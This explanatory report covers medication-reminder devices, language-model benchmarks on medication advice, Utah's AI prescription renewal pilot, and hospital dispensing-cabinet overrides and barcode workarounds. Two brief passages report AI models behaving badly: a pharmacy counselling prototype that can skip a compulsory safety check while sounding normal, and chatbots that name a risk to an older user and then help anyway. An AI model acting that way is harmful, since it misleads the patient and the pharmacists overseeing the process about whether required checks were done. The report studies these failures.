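The mean usability score was 70.2, just above the researchers' benchmark of 68. But the scores differed widely between two groups tested at different times. The first 15 pairs averaged 79.0. The next 20 pairs, one of which didn't give a score, averaged 63.3, which is below the benchmark, although Basapur describes both groups as above average. The second group was slightly faster and made far fewer errors, so poorer performance doesn't explain its lower rating. Basapur suggests that staff may have given the first group more attention. If so, people using the assistant at home, without staff, might also rate it lower.

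Participants' comments fit the middling score. Of the 34 pairs who filled in the questionnaire, 27 found the device easy to use, but 20 thought they would need technical support and 23 felt they had a lot to learn first. Many called it bulky. One carer said that a ping on her phone wouldn't be enough and that she needed to know if the person hadn't taken the dose.

The US National Institute on Aging paid for the study, but the manufacturer was closely involved. HiDO's chief executive and chief technology officer co-wrote the paper, and the company's staff helped to define what counted as an error and to demonstrate the device. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on them.

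The study is also limited to people who were willing to try a machine with cameras, most of whom had a degree. Of the 316 pairs the researchers contacted, 125 declined, more than three for each pair that took part. Another 76 hadn't decided when enrolment closed. Some people may have declined because they didn't want a hospital visit, even for $75 each.

A test of the HiDO medication device in homes has begun. UC Davis Health announced it this autumn in *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026). The university lists two studies. One is open to people with dementia aged 65 or over in Folsom, California, where the device's maker is based. The other, a randomised trial, isn't accepting patients yet. It will assign 120 people with dementia either to the device or to their usual bottles or blister packs, and follow them for 12 months.

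The randomised trial will measure adherence as its main outcome, and will also record hospital admissions, emergency visits, cognition and the burden on carers. If the researchers measure adherence with the device's own log in one group and tablet counts in the other, they will repeat the weakness of the Calgary trial. Like ADHERE's registry entry, the listing doesn't include falls or low blood sugar as separate outcomes.

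### Inferring from video that someone took a pill

An ordinary camera cannot show a tablet reaching the stomach, so the software has to infer this from visible events. Typically it identifies the person's face, detects a tablet in the hand and tracks the hand to the mouth. It may also check for a drink or an empty palm afterwards. If it detects enough of these events in the right order, it records the dose as taken.

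Other devices infer the same thing from less evidence. An early plan for the New Hampshire robot, described when UNH won a $2.8 million grant, was to put a sensor near the pill bottle. If the sensor detected no movement when a dose was due, the robot would remind the person, and after a few failed reminders it would alert a carer elsewhere. The table shows what each kind of signal can establish.

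| Signal | What the device detects | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer (MATCHA) | The person says yes | She misremembers, or means only some of the tablets |
| Movement near the bottle (early New Hampshire plan) | Someone moved something | She was dusting the shelf, or she took the dose from a pillbox elsewhere |
| Image of the bottle (Pepper) | The bottle is in view | The image gives no information about swallowing, so the robot asks the user to confirm |
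| Face recognition and video (HiDO) | The right person appears to take a tablet | She hides it in her cheek, drops it out of view or spits it out later |

The movement sensor is more informative when it records no movement. If nobody has touched the only bottle, nobody has taken a tablet from it. Movement is much weaker evidence that someone took a tablet, because people pick up bottles for many reasons.

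Face recognition identifies who is standing at the machine. If a couple both take tablets, it can stop a husband from collecting his wife's dose, though she could still leave the tablet where he will find it. The machine may also fail to recognise the right person, for example in a dark kitchen at night, and stay locked.

Video can also mislead when the person isn't trying to deceive anyone. A hand may cover the tablet, two small tablets may look like one, or the person may turn away to reach for water. Someone with swallowing difficulties may keep a tablet in their mouth long after the recording ends. Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect, because the person is trying to make the same movements that the software is designed to recognise.

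The Chicago study shows the difficulty clearly. Basapur presents the device as verifying that people have taken their medicine, but does not report how accurately it does so. Participants swallowed nothing; the researchers asked them to act out taking a tablet and counted a convincing performance as a success. If the device logged these performances as doses taken, those entries were false.

A proper test would need people to either swallow a harmless tablet or fake it by dropping the tablet or hiding it in their hand or cheek, in a random order that the software's developers don't know. If the software detected all 150 faked doses in such a test, the testers could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of fakes like those. The test would need to include people with tremor, poor eyesight and dementia, whose movements may look quite different from a young volunteer's.

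Even an accurate camera would raise a fair number of false alarms. Suppose Mrs Alder swallows 95% of her doses, and the software classifies 95% of swallowed doses and 95% of missed ones correctly. Out of 2,000 doses, she takes 1,900 and misses 100. The software reports 95 of the missed doses and overlooks five. It also reports 95 swallowed doses as missed, so half of its alerts are wrong. If she takes tablets twice a day, her son would get an alert roughly every five days.

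Her son could probably accept that, especially if he could watch the clip before phoning her, though she may object to being filmed in her kitchen. But these averages assume that mistakes happen at random. If she hides her sleeping pill in her cheek every night, the software may record it as taken every night, and her son would see no missed doses.

What the device does after an alert matters as much as its accuracy. A false alert that leads to a phone call wastes a few minutes, but if the dispenser offers the dose again, as Hero's did, each of those 95 mistakes could lead to a double dose.

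## Tests of language models on medication decisions

An assistant that reminds someone to take their tablets is repeating a prescriber's schedule, but when it answers a question such as "may I take this with my other tablets?", it gives advice that nobody has checked and that the person may act on within a minute. The question is also usually incomplete, because people describe the problem they have noticed and leave out whatever seems unrelated.

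Suppose Mrs Alder asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her sore knee. A few days of ibuprofen would be fine for many adults, but it could cause her serious bleeding because she takes an anticoagulant. If her kidneys are weak, it could also damage them further. An assistant linked to her dispenser might have a record of the anticoagulant, but it probably wouldn't have information about her kidneys, and she has no reason to mention them when asking about her knee.

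A common rule for once-daily tablets is to take a missed dose when the person remembers it, unless the next is nearly due. This is wrong if the drug has different instructions for missed doses, or if the person already took the tablet and forgot doing so.

### A test that withholds facts

*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called GeriMedBench. Each of its 76 constructed cases describes an older person with several conditions and lists some candidate medicines, but omits facts that could change the advice. The AI system can ask up to three questions, and a program answers each one from a hidden record without revealing anything else. The system must then recommend a medicine, list medicines to avoid, cautions and alternatives, and link this advice to evidence.

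In one case, a 79-year-old needs pain relief, and the options include aspirin and related anti-inflammatory drugs. Asking about kidney function reveals a kidney risk, and asking about stomach problems reveals a history that makes ulcers and bleeding more likely. The reference answer is acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain). A system that answered the first message without asking any questions could easily have chosen one of the dangerous drugs.

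The researchers took the correct answers from Korean and Japanese guidance on prescribing for older people and used language models only to vary the wording. They also wrote 201 cases, based mainly on American and European guidance, in which the system sees the whole record from the start.

### How ATLAS reaches its advice

ATLAS, the researchers' own system, starts from a network of guideline rules that link medicines to conditions, risks, monitoring and alternatives. For each patient, it keeps the rules that apply, drops those that don't, and marks the ones that depend on missing information. The result is the patient's conflict graph. If nobody has mentioned kidney disease, ATLAS treats it as unknown rather than absent.

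The unresolved rules determine what ATLAS asks. It starts with the most serious unresolved risk, and if two are equally serious, it picks the one that affects more decisions. After each answer, it rebuilds the graph and revises only the advice that depends on the new fact. It stops when no missing fact could change the plan, when it has no useful question left, or when it has asked all three questions.

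ATLAS then rules out dangerous medicines, adds cautions and monitoring, and makes recommendations, always in that order. If a medicine is on both the "avoid" and "recommend" lists, ATLAS treats it as one to avoid. A final safety gate sends back any plan that still contains a conflict. When the researchers removed this gate, unsafe recommendations rose from none to 27% of the 201 cases. Without the patient's conflict graph, they rose to 52%.

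ATLAS, which Wang and colleagues describe as a team of agents, calls no outside language model when it gives advice. It follows a table of rules that the researchers extracted from 117 practice runs on 39 other cases, and its questions come from templates. Its results are therefore better evidence for explicit rules than for chatbots.

### What the systems scored

An answer counts as complete only if the recommendation, the medicines to avoid, the cautions, the alternatives and the evidence are all correct and nothing in it is unsafe.

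| System | Complete answers, full record | Complete answers, facts withheld | Unsafe advice, full record | Unsafe advice, facts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 92.0% | 23.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 38.3% | 7.9% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.9% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.4% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 10.5% |

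When the systems had to ask for the missing facts, even ATLAS gave a complete answer in only 18 of 76 cases, and the best general model did so in six. The two test sets use different cases and guidelines, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop. ATLAS scored 73.9% for uncovering relevant facts but only 44.2% for correctly changing its advice afterwards.

Advice can score low for completeness without being dangerous, since one missing caution is enough to fail a case. When given the full record, Gemini identified 99% of the medicines that patients should avoid, and lost most of its marks on recommendations, cautions and alternatives. MedGemma, a smaller medical model, gave no unsafe advice when facts were missing, but it gave no complete answers either.

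The two models at the bottom of the table are small, and a manufacturer might choose a model of this size to save money or to keep health data inside the home. When facts were missing, each gave unsafe advice in more than one case in ten.

ATLAS also had an advantage over the general models because it had the guideline rules in an organised form, while they relied mostly on their training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of this advantage from that of the rest of the design. In 612 simpler cases about a single disease, Gemini did almost as well as ATLAS, with 92.6% complete answers against 94.1%. Newer general models may do better on the harder cases too.

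An automated evaluator produced all these figures by comparing each answer with the reference. Even if the evaluator made no mistakes, finding no unsafe advice in 76 cases would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

Three clinicians also compared answers from ATLAS and Gemini in 40 of the cases, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred ATLAS in 28 cases and Gemini in five, and the other seven were ties. By majority vote, they flagged potentially unsafe advice in two of Gemini's answers and one of ATLAS's. The evaluator had found no unsafe ATLAS advice in either set, so it evidently missed a problem that the clinicians noticed. One case in 40 is a rate of 2.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as 13%. The clinicians also agreed with one another considerably more on some criteria than on others.

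### Requests that are riskier for older people

GeriMedBench tests whether a system can find a hidden medical fact. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *GRANDGUARD* whether chatbots notice that an ordinary request may be dangerous for the older person making it. They defined 50 types of risk in five areas: mental well-being, money, health, privacy and toxicity (including manipulation and ageism). They drew these types from 1,000 posts in an online eldercare forum, 25 reports of harm involving AI, and six earlier studies with older people, carers and clinicians.

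Three researchers wrote ten example requests for each type of risk, 500 in total. A language model expanded these into 10,000 candidates, and GPT-5.1 filtered them, leaving 3,249. Each request had to show that it concerned an older person, match the intended risk and include no safety precautions. The researchers also produced a safe version of each request.

They then gave ten models the same 500 risky requests. A reply passed only if it named the risk and avoided encouraging or helping with anything harmful. The last column gives the pass rate with the researchers' safeguard, which first analyses the request and then gives the model instructions for answering safely.

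| Model | Passed both criteria | Failed one | Failed both | Passed with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 57.8% | 13.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% | 72.0% |

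Seven of the ten models failed more than half the time, but most failures were on one criterion. A reply fails if it gives harmless advice without mentioning the risk, or if it mentions the risk and then helps anyway. The second kind of failure is much worse, but the combined failure rate doesn't distinguish between them.

Some models identified risks but did not account for them in their replies. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests, it labelled 95.2% of them unsafe, yet only 45.0% of its replies passed. The 95.2% figure probably overstates its ability to identify unsafe requests a little, because every request in that exercise was risky and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Still, the gap suggests that a separate check before the reply could help, and the safeguard's results support this.

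The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The safeguard tells the model to explain the risk briefly and offer a safer alternative, which is very close to what the judges were looking for. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, made the initial judgements, and the researchers settled the 18% of cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.1 also helped to choose the requests and answered them. In a separate check, members of the public mostly agreed with the safety labels, but they aren't pharmacists and could easily miss a bad answer about a drug interaction.

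Fan and colleagues don't report a separate failure rate for medicines, so their results can't show how often these models mishandle questions about them. Their policy does cover such questions. It classes a request as unsafe if the person wants to ignore a doctor's advice and rely on a homemade herbal tea, but it allows general questions, such as what side effects statins commonly have.

The policy is stricter for people with cognitive decline. Any request from them that involves a medical decision counts as unsafe unless they only want information. If Mrs Alder mentioned her memory loss and asked for help deciding whether to skip tonight's sleeping pill, her request would count as unsafe, even if her doctor had told her to take the pill only when she needs it. By contrast, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that she can decide unless someone shows otherwise.

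The researchers also trained a filter, Llama Guard 3, on their examples, which raised its accuracy at spotting risky requests from 63.3% to 96.2%. Half the requests in that test were risky. If only 2% of requests in a home were risky, the same error rates would produce about two false warnings for every correct one. These would add to the irritation, and people may learn to ignore all the warnings.

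### Combining a fixed procedure with a language model

Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, tried to combine rules, which ATLAS relies on, with a language model's judgement, which chatbots rely on. Their prototype advises customers about emergency contraceptive pills, which Finnish pharmacies sell without a prescription but with compulsory counselling. These customers are not older adults, but a home assistant would face the same design problem.

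The team's earlier version followed fixed conversational paths and was too rigid to be of much use. MATCHA's fixed paths failed similarly when people gave unexpected replies. A language model handles people's own words better. For example, the pharmacy's list of conditions that rule out certain pills includes "severe malabsorption disorder", but a customer is more likely to mention coeliac disease. The list also includes asthma, but only if the person takes a particular kind of drug for it, so the system has to ask.

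In the new prototype, a written procedure sets out each step of the conversation, how risky an error there would be, how to check that the step has succeeded and what comes next. One language-model agent talks to the customer, another matches the customer's words to the pharmacy's list, and a third looks up which pills are safe. The agents use ordinary search tools for the matching because the model was unreliable on its own. When several entries were similar, such as potato starch and corn starch, it sometimes chose the first one or none. The search tool returns all the close matches, so the agent can ask which one the customer means.

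Mrs Alder could run into the same problem by asking about "my heart pill", which might mean her anticoagulant or her blood pressure tablet. An assistant that picked one without telling her could give good advice about the wrong drug.

Because the model was flexible, it could respond confidently but skip a step when a conversation departed from the procedure. If it skipped the check for other illnesses and medicines, the customer could get a pill that was unsafe for her, even though the conversation might have sounded normal. It would probably be safer to let the language model interpret what people say and use ordinary software to prevent the process from continuing until every compulsory question has an answer.

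Sabel and colleagues haven't formally evaluated the prototype, so they can't say how often it skips steps or whether the combination is safer than either approach alone. They recommend that a person supervise such a system at first, with less supervision as it proves reliable.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying gradual supervision of this kind with real patients. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary published by Stanford University. The system can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. The pilot is open to adults generally, so its results aren't specific to older people.

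Utah waived the state laws that would have prevented AI from refilling prescriptions. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The plan has three phases over 12 months. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says this phase covers the first 250 patients. In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the system passed the other 28% to a doctor.

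In 1,000 requests at these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. If the system worked alone, those patients would get their medicines anyway. The risk to them may be limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy classed the reported disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk" on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

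The sample was small, and the doctors who reviewed the recommendations worked for Doctronic. They may also have agreed with the system more readily if they saw its recommendation before deciding for themselves. The state has started an independent review. Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The pilot tested different decisions, so its lower figure doesn't show that the system got worse, but it is a good reason not to assume that results from one task apply to another.

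A renewal, like the answer to Mrs Alder's question about ibuprofen, can depend on facts that the patient doesn't report. The American College of Physicians listed such facts in a letter of June 2026: new symptoms, laboratory results, interactions and how regularly the patient has been taking the medicine. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. A record would supply some of the missing facts, such as old test results, but it wouldn't show that Mrs Alder nearly fell in the bathroom on Wednesday unless she had told someone.

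The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the signatories wanted the state to halt the programme because the medicines can have side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) cited the doctors' review of every refill in the first phase in its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*.

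That safeguard is temporary. According to Perrone, doctors were still reviewing every order in July, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Perrone also reports that the five-member board overseeing the programme at the time consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that by October Utah's experiment also included pilots with three other companies, and that two large health systems had joined.

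### From single questions to months at home

GeriMedBench allows three questions and GrandGuard uses single messages, but a household assistant might talk to the same person every day for a year. Sabel and colleagues note that language models are more likely to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. If Mrs Alder mentions an old stomach ulcer in March, the assistant may not use that fact when she asks about her knee in September. A separate list of her conditions would help, as long as someone updates it when they change.

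The simulated patient in GeriMedBench also answers every relevant question accurately. A real patient may say her kidneys are fine because nobody has told her otherwise, or may confuse a drug she takes now with one she stopped last year. The test would be more realistic if some simulated patients answered wrongly or said they didn't know.

Even a small error rate becomes a larger risk with repeated use. GPT-5 gave unsafe advice in 0.5% of the cases with a full record. At that error rate, if Mrs Alder asked an assistant two questions a week, she would have a 41% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in a year. Her everyday questions would probably be easier than the test cases, which would lower the risk. But after fifty good answers she might stop checking with her pharmacist, and then an unsafe one would be more likely to harm her.

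A written test also can't measure what people do with an answer. Mrs Alder may hear "you can take paracetamol" and head for the cupboard before the speaker states the maximum dose. She may also buy ibuprofen without asking, and a test that begins with a question can't include that.

Researchers could study some of this safely by first having an assistant draft replies to the questions that older people ask at home. For several months, a pharmacist with the current medical record would correct each draft before sending it. The corrections would give an error rate for real questions, including vague questions and those with half-remembered details. To learn whether the advice helped people, researchers would later need to give them the assistant's own answers and record falls, bleeding and hospital visits.

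## Overrides and audits in hospitals and care homes

Hospitals have long used locked cabinets that dispense drugs and record each withdrawal, and staff sometimes need to override the lock. A home dispenser controlled by an AI assistant also needs an override, and someone has to review its records.

### Orders, reviews and withdrawals

A doctor enters an order on the hospital's computer. A pharmacist reviews the dose and route and checks for allergies, interactions and duplicate treatments. Once the pharmacist approves the order, the drug appears in the patient's profile on the dispensing cabinet's screen. The nurse signs in, selects the patient and chooses from the approved drugs listed there. The cabinet then unlocks the drawer and records the withdrawal.

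An override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. US accreditation rules made two exceptions to this review, according to Miller, Shah and colleagues in *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*. One was for urgent cases in which a delay would harm the patient. The other was for a doctor or similar practitioner who orders, prepares and gives the drug personally, as an anaesthetist does.

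The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit, would restrict overrides to drugs that patients may need in an emergency, such as antidotes, life-sustaining drugs, and medicines for acute pain or vomiting that won't stop. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) argued against listing drugs for override at all, because staff may take the list as permission to withdraw those drugs at any time. ISMP accepts a list but still wants a good reason for each override.

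Two of the Pennsylvania reports show that a pharmacist's review can catch drug allergies. One patient received two doses of an antibiotic related to penicillin before a pharmacist noticed a recorded penicillin allergy. In the other, a pharmacist saw that a patient due for urgent morphine was allergic to it and contacted the doctor, but a nurse had already used an override to give the dose. Neither patient came to serious harm.

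### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan and asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the dispensing cabinet at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. At 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, instead took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

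ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reconstructs the error from a federal inspection report. At each of these points, something could have stopped it:

1. Vaught typed "VE" under Murphey's profile. The cabinet was searching generic names, so it didn't find the approved order, which was under midazolam.
2. She used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs. The hospital classed paralysing drugs as high-risk but had no special precautions for withdrawing them this way.
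3. She typed "VE" again, while talking to a trainee, and chose the first result.
4. A red box on the screen warned that the drug should go with an urgent order. She carried on.
5. The vial held a powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. She turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and didn't read the name on the front.
6. The vial's metal seal carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. She missed it or misunderstood it.
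7. The radiology department didn't yet have barcode scanning, which could have compared the vial with the order.
8. She left after giving the injection. A technician could see Murphey on camera and thought she was resting, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether she was breathing.

About half an hour later, a hospital transporter found Murphey unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but she died the next day after they withdrew life support.

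These checks weren't independent. Once Vaught believed she was holding Versed, she had little reason to examine the vial. The Pennsylvania reports describe a milder case. Nurses at one hospital confused diazepam, a sedative, with diltiazem, a heart drug, and when the cabinet opened a drawer, they took it as confirmation that they had chosen correctly. A person whose home dispenser drops tablets into a cup may well assume, in the same way, that they are the right ones.

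Witnesses disagreed about how unusual the override was. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used overrides every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids without one, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. Another former Vanderbilt nurse testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death, according to the University of Florida (2022). Both accounts could be true, because people may keep using a shortcut after the original problem ends.

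In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A state investigator told the court that the health department believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the department didn't penalise it.

The error was poorly recorded. Vaught had written "Versed" on the bag that held the vial, and Murphey's medical record contained no entry for vecuronium. Only the cabinet had recorded the drug that Vaught withdrew. Nobody could work out how much she had injected, because the two leftover syringes had identical labels. KFF Health News reports that the hospital didn't tell regulators about the error, although the law required it to, and that regulators learned of it months later from an anonymous tip.

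A home log could go wrong in the same way as the label on the bag. If Mrs Alder takes her diabetes tablet but tells her assistant that she took her blood pressure tablet, a log based on the conversation will contain her mistake. The dispenser's sensors might show which tablet came out.

### How often staff use overrides

A low override rate doesn't show that the overrides were necessary, and a high one may be reasonable in an emergency department.

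In *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022) directly examined whether overrides were necessary in a children's emergency department. They found that many weren't for emergencies and that staff could have avoided them. If this happens even in an emergency department, urgency is unlikely to explain most overrides on quieter wards.

Miller and colleagues examined all 59 overrides during three months in 2006 at a psychiatric hospital in Nashville. Its pharmacy was open day and night, so staff always had a pharmacist to ask. The most common reason for an override was acute agitation, and the drug staff withdrew most often was injected lorazepam, a sedative.

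Nine of the 59 overrides (15%) involved an error, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 27%. Three patients received a drug with no documented order, two received the wrong drug, two the wrong dose and one a drug by the wrong route. The ninth received lorazepam despite an allergy warning. The study had no comparison group of ordinary withdrawals, so it can't show how much of the risk came from the override itself.

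When an override has no order on record, the cause is often a paperwork problem. Miller and colleagues cite another study in which 55 of 470 overrides had no matching order. In 47 of these cases, a doctor had ordered the drug but nobody had documented the order properly, for example because the doctor gave it aloud. The other eight were errors or near misses, and finding them requires investigating all 55.

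Staff also use overrides because the normal procedure is inconvenient. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* lists queues at the cabinet, insufficient training and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write orders promptly. At home, the equivalent would be a pharmacist who updates the dispenser on the day a prescription changes. If the update takes a week, the family will probably start giving tablets straight from the box.

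### Training, drug lists and privileges

Hospitals can try to reduce overrides by teaching staff, cutting the list of drugs available or limiting who may override. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* tested all three over 60 weeks in 2019 and early 2020 in a surgical intensive care unit run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The analysis covered 1,783 overrides, mainly of controlled drugs and antibiotics, for 616 patients.

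| Measure | Overrides overall | Overrides for fentanyl infusions |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one training of nurses | Significant fall | Significant fall |
| Restricted list of drugs | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Reduced override privileges | No significant effect | Significant fall |

Nurses obtained fentanyl, a strong opioid, by override more often than any other item. Across all medicines in the cabinet, the monthly override rate fell from 7.63% to 2.90% after November 2019.

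The study doesn't show that drug lists are useless. Training seems to have come first, so there were fewer unnecessary overrides left to prevent when the unit introduced the restrictions. The study also had no comparison unit. The researchers counted overrides, not errors, so they couldn't tell whether patients were safer. Nurses can sometimes get round a restriction without an override. The Pennsylvania reports mention staff who opened the cabinet with its inventory function, which is meant for counting stock.

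At Miller's hospital, managers responded to the nine errors by shortening the list and requiring a reason before each override. They also stopped stocking one injected antipsychotic, to make it harder to pick the wrong drug for an agitated patient. The study ended before anyone could measure the effect.

One-to-one training is harder to arrange in a private home, where a patient with memory loss, her son and a changing group of paid carers might each override the machine. A built-in restriction applies to all of them, so it may matter more at home than it did on a ward of trained nurses.

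### The five-letter search

Vaught found vecuronium after typing two letters. In 2019 ISMP recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name when staff search during an override. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, published in 2022, describes seven more reports in which staff searched with three letters or fewer and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. One of them also involved Versed and vecuronium. Because hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, there were probably many more.

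The rule works when two names differ within the first five letters:

| Names | Opening letters in common | Would five letters separate them? | Reported result of a mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versed and vecuronium | 2 | Yes | Murphey's death |
| Ketamine and ketorolac | 3 | Yes | Bleeding that needed treatment |
| Hydroxyzine and hydralazine | 4 | Yes | A large drop in blood pressure |
| Hydroxyzine and hydroxychloroquine | 7 | No | None in these reports |

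ISMP's president emeritus, Michael Cohen, told KFF Health News that five letters would almost eliminate such errors, because few cabinets hold two drugs with the same first five letters. But in *Using name overlap analysis to understand medication name search safety*, Flynn, Mieure and Myers (2024) generated 20,020 lists of drug names and found that singling out a drug could take anything from 3 to 29 characters. ISMP's *Call to Action*, which discusses their results, reports that the most similar pair on a list typically shared their first 14 characters, or their first six if the list contained only high-risk drugs.

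These are worst cases, and most pairs of names differ much earlier, so Cohen may still be right about most mix-ups. ISMP now prefers a search that requires more letters until only one drug is left, and supports the five-letter rule in the meantime.

Longer searches take time and require correct spelling. Ruffini and Sanchez, in *Medication safety and pediatric health*, describe how a children's hospital system in Texas moved from one-letter to five-letter searches. In simulated withdrawals, nurses took 11 seconds on average, and 65% needed no help with spelling. Those who needed help preferred asking a colleague to checking the list provided. The hospital system excluded anaesthesia carts from the change. Ruffini and Sanchez don't report error rates before and after the change, so their results show that the rule is workable but not how many mistakes it prevents.

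Some delays can be very long even when the average is 11 seconds. A nurse near Atlanta told KFF Health News that she spent almost 20 minutes looking for the anti-inflammatory drug Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. She got it from an old cart the hospital kept for power cuts. In an emergency, such a delay could do more harm than the mix-ups the rule prevents.

Older adults speak to a household assistant instead of typing drug names. They may say "my water tablet", or mispronounce a brand name that the pharmacy no longer supplies. ISMP cites research suggesting that a drug's purpose is the most useful detail for telling similar names apart. The assistant could therefore ask Mrs Alder whether she means the tablet for her blood pressure or the one that prevents clots, rather than asking her to spell the name.

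### Barcode scanning at the bedside

In bedside scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the order. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* reports that scanning has reduced administration errors by as much as 54%, though this is not a typical result. Four systematic reviews cited in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, patient or route but does little to prevent medicines being given at the wrong time. The results varied considerably between studies.

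Scanning works only if nurses use it as intended. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) studied 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review that covers this study, reports that the nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of cases. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the morning round. The review rates the study as low quality, and not every workaround puts a patient at risk. Still, designers can't assume that people will scan every dose just because the scanner works.

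Many workarounds have practical causes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that interruptions, poor connections, unreadable or missing barcodes and a bad fit with nurses' routines hindered barcode scanning.

Other workarounds produce a record that looks correct. ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, based on 93 responses in 2026, describes nurses scanning a substitute barcode, such as a picture found online, instead of the one on the medicine. Only 53% of respondents said their hospital had fully adopted steps to prevent this. Some staff scan after giving the drug, when the scan can no longer prevent an error. Users may also think the scanner's beep confirms that the drug is right, when it may mean only that the scanner has read the code.

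Staff scan less often during overrides, when no pharmacist has reviewed the order. Nurses at Miller's hospital normally scanned 97% of medicines, but during the 59 overrides they scanned the medicine in 37 cases (63%) and the patient's armband in 34 (58%). Medicines therefore went unscanned about 12 times as often during overrides. This is understandable, because it is hard to scan the wrist of someone who is agitated or having a seizure. But estimates of the risk should not assume that pharmacist review and scanning fail independently.

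Medicines are harder to scan in British hospitals than in American ones because of how they are supplied, which is closer to how people get them at home. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that American hospitals mostly use individually packaged single doses, while British wards use original packs and often the patient's own medicines from home. Different manufacturers use different barcodes for the same drug. If Mrs Alder's pharmacy switches supplier, her dispenser may reject the correct tablets. Her son might then keep the old box and scan that instead, so the check would not catch a wrong drug.

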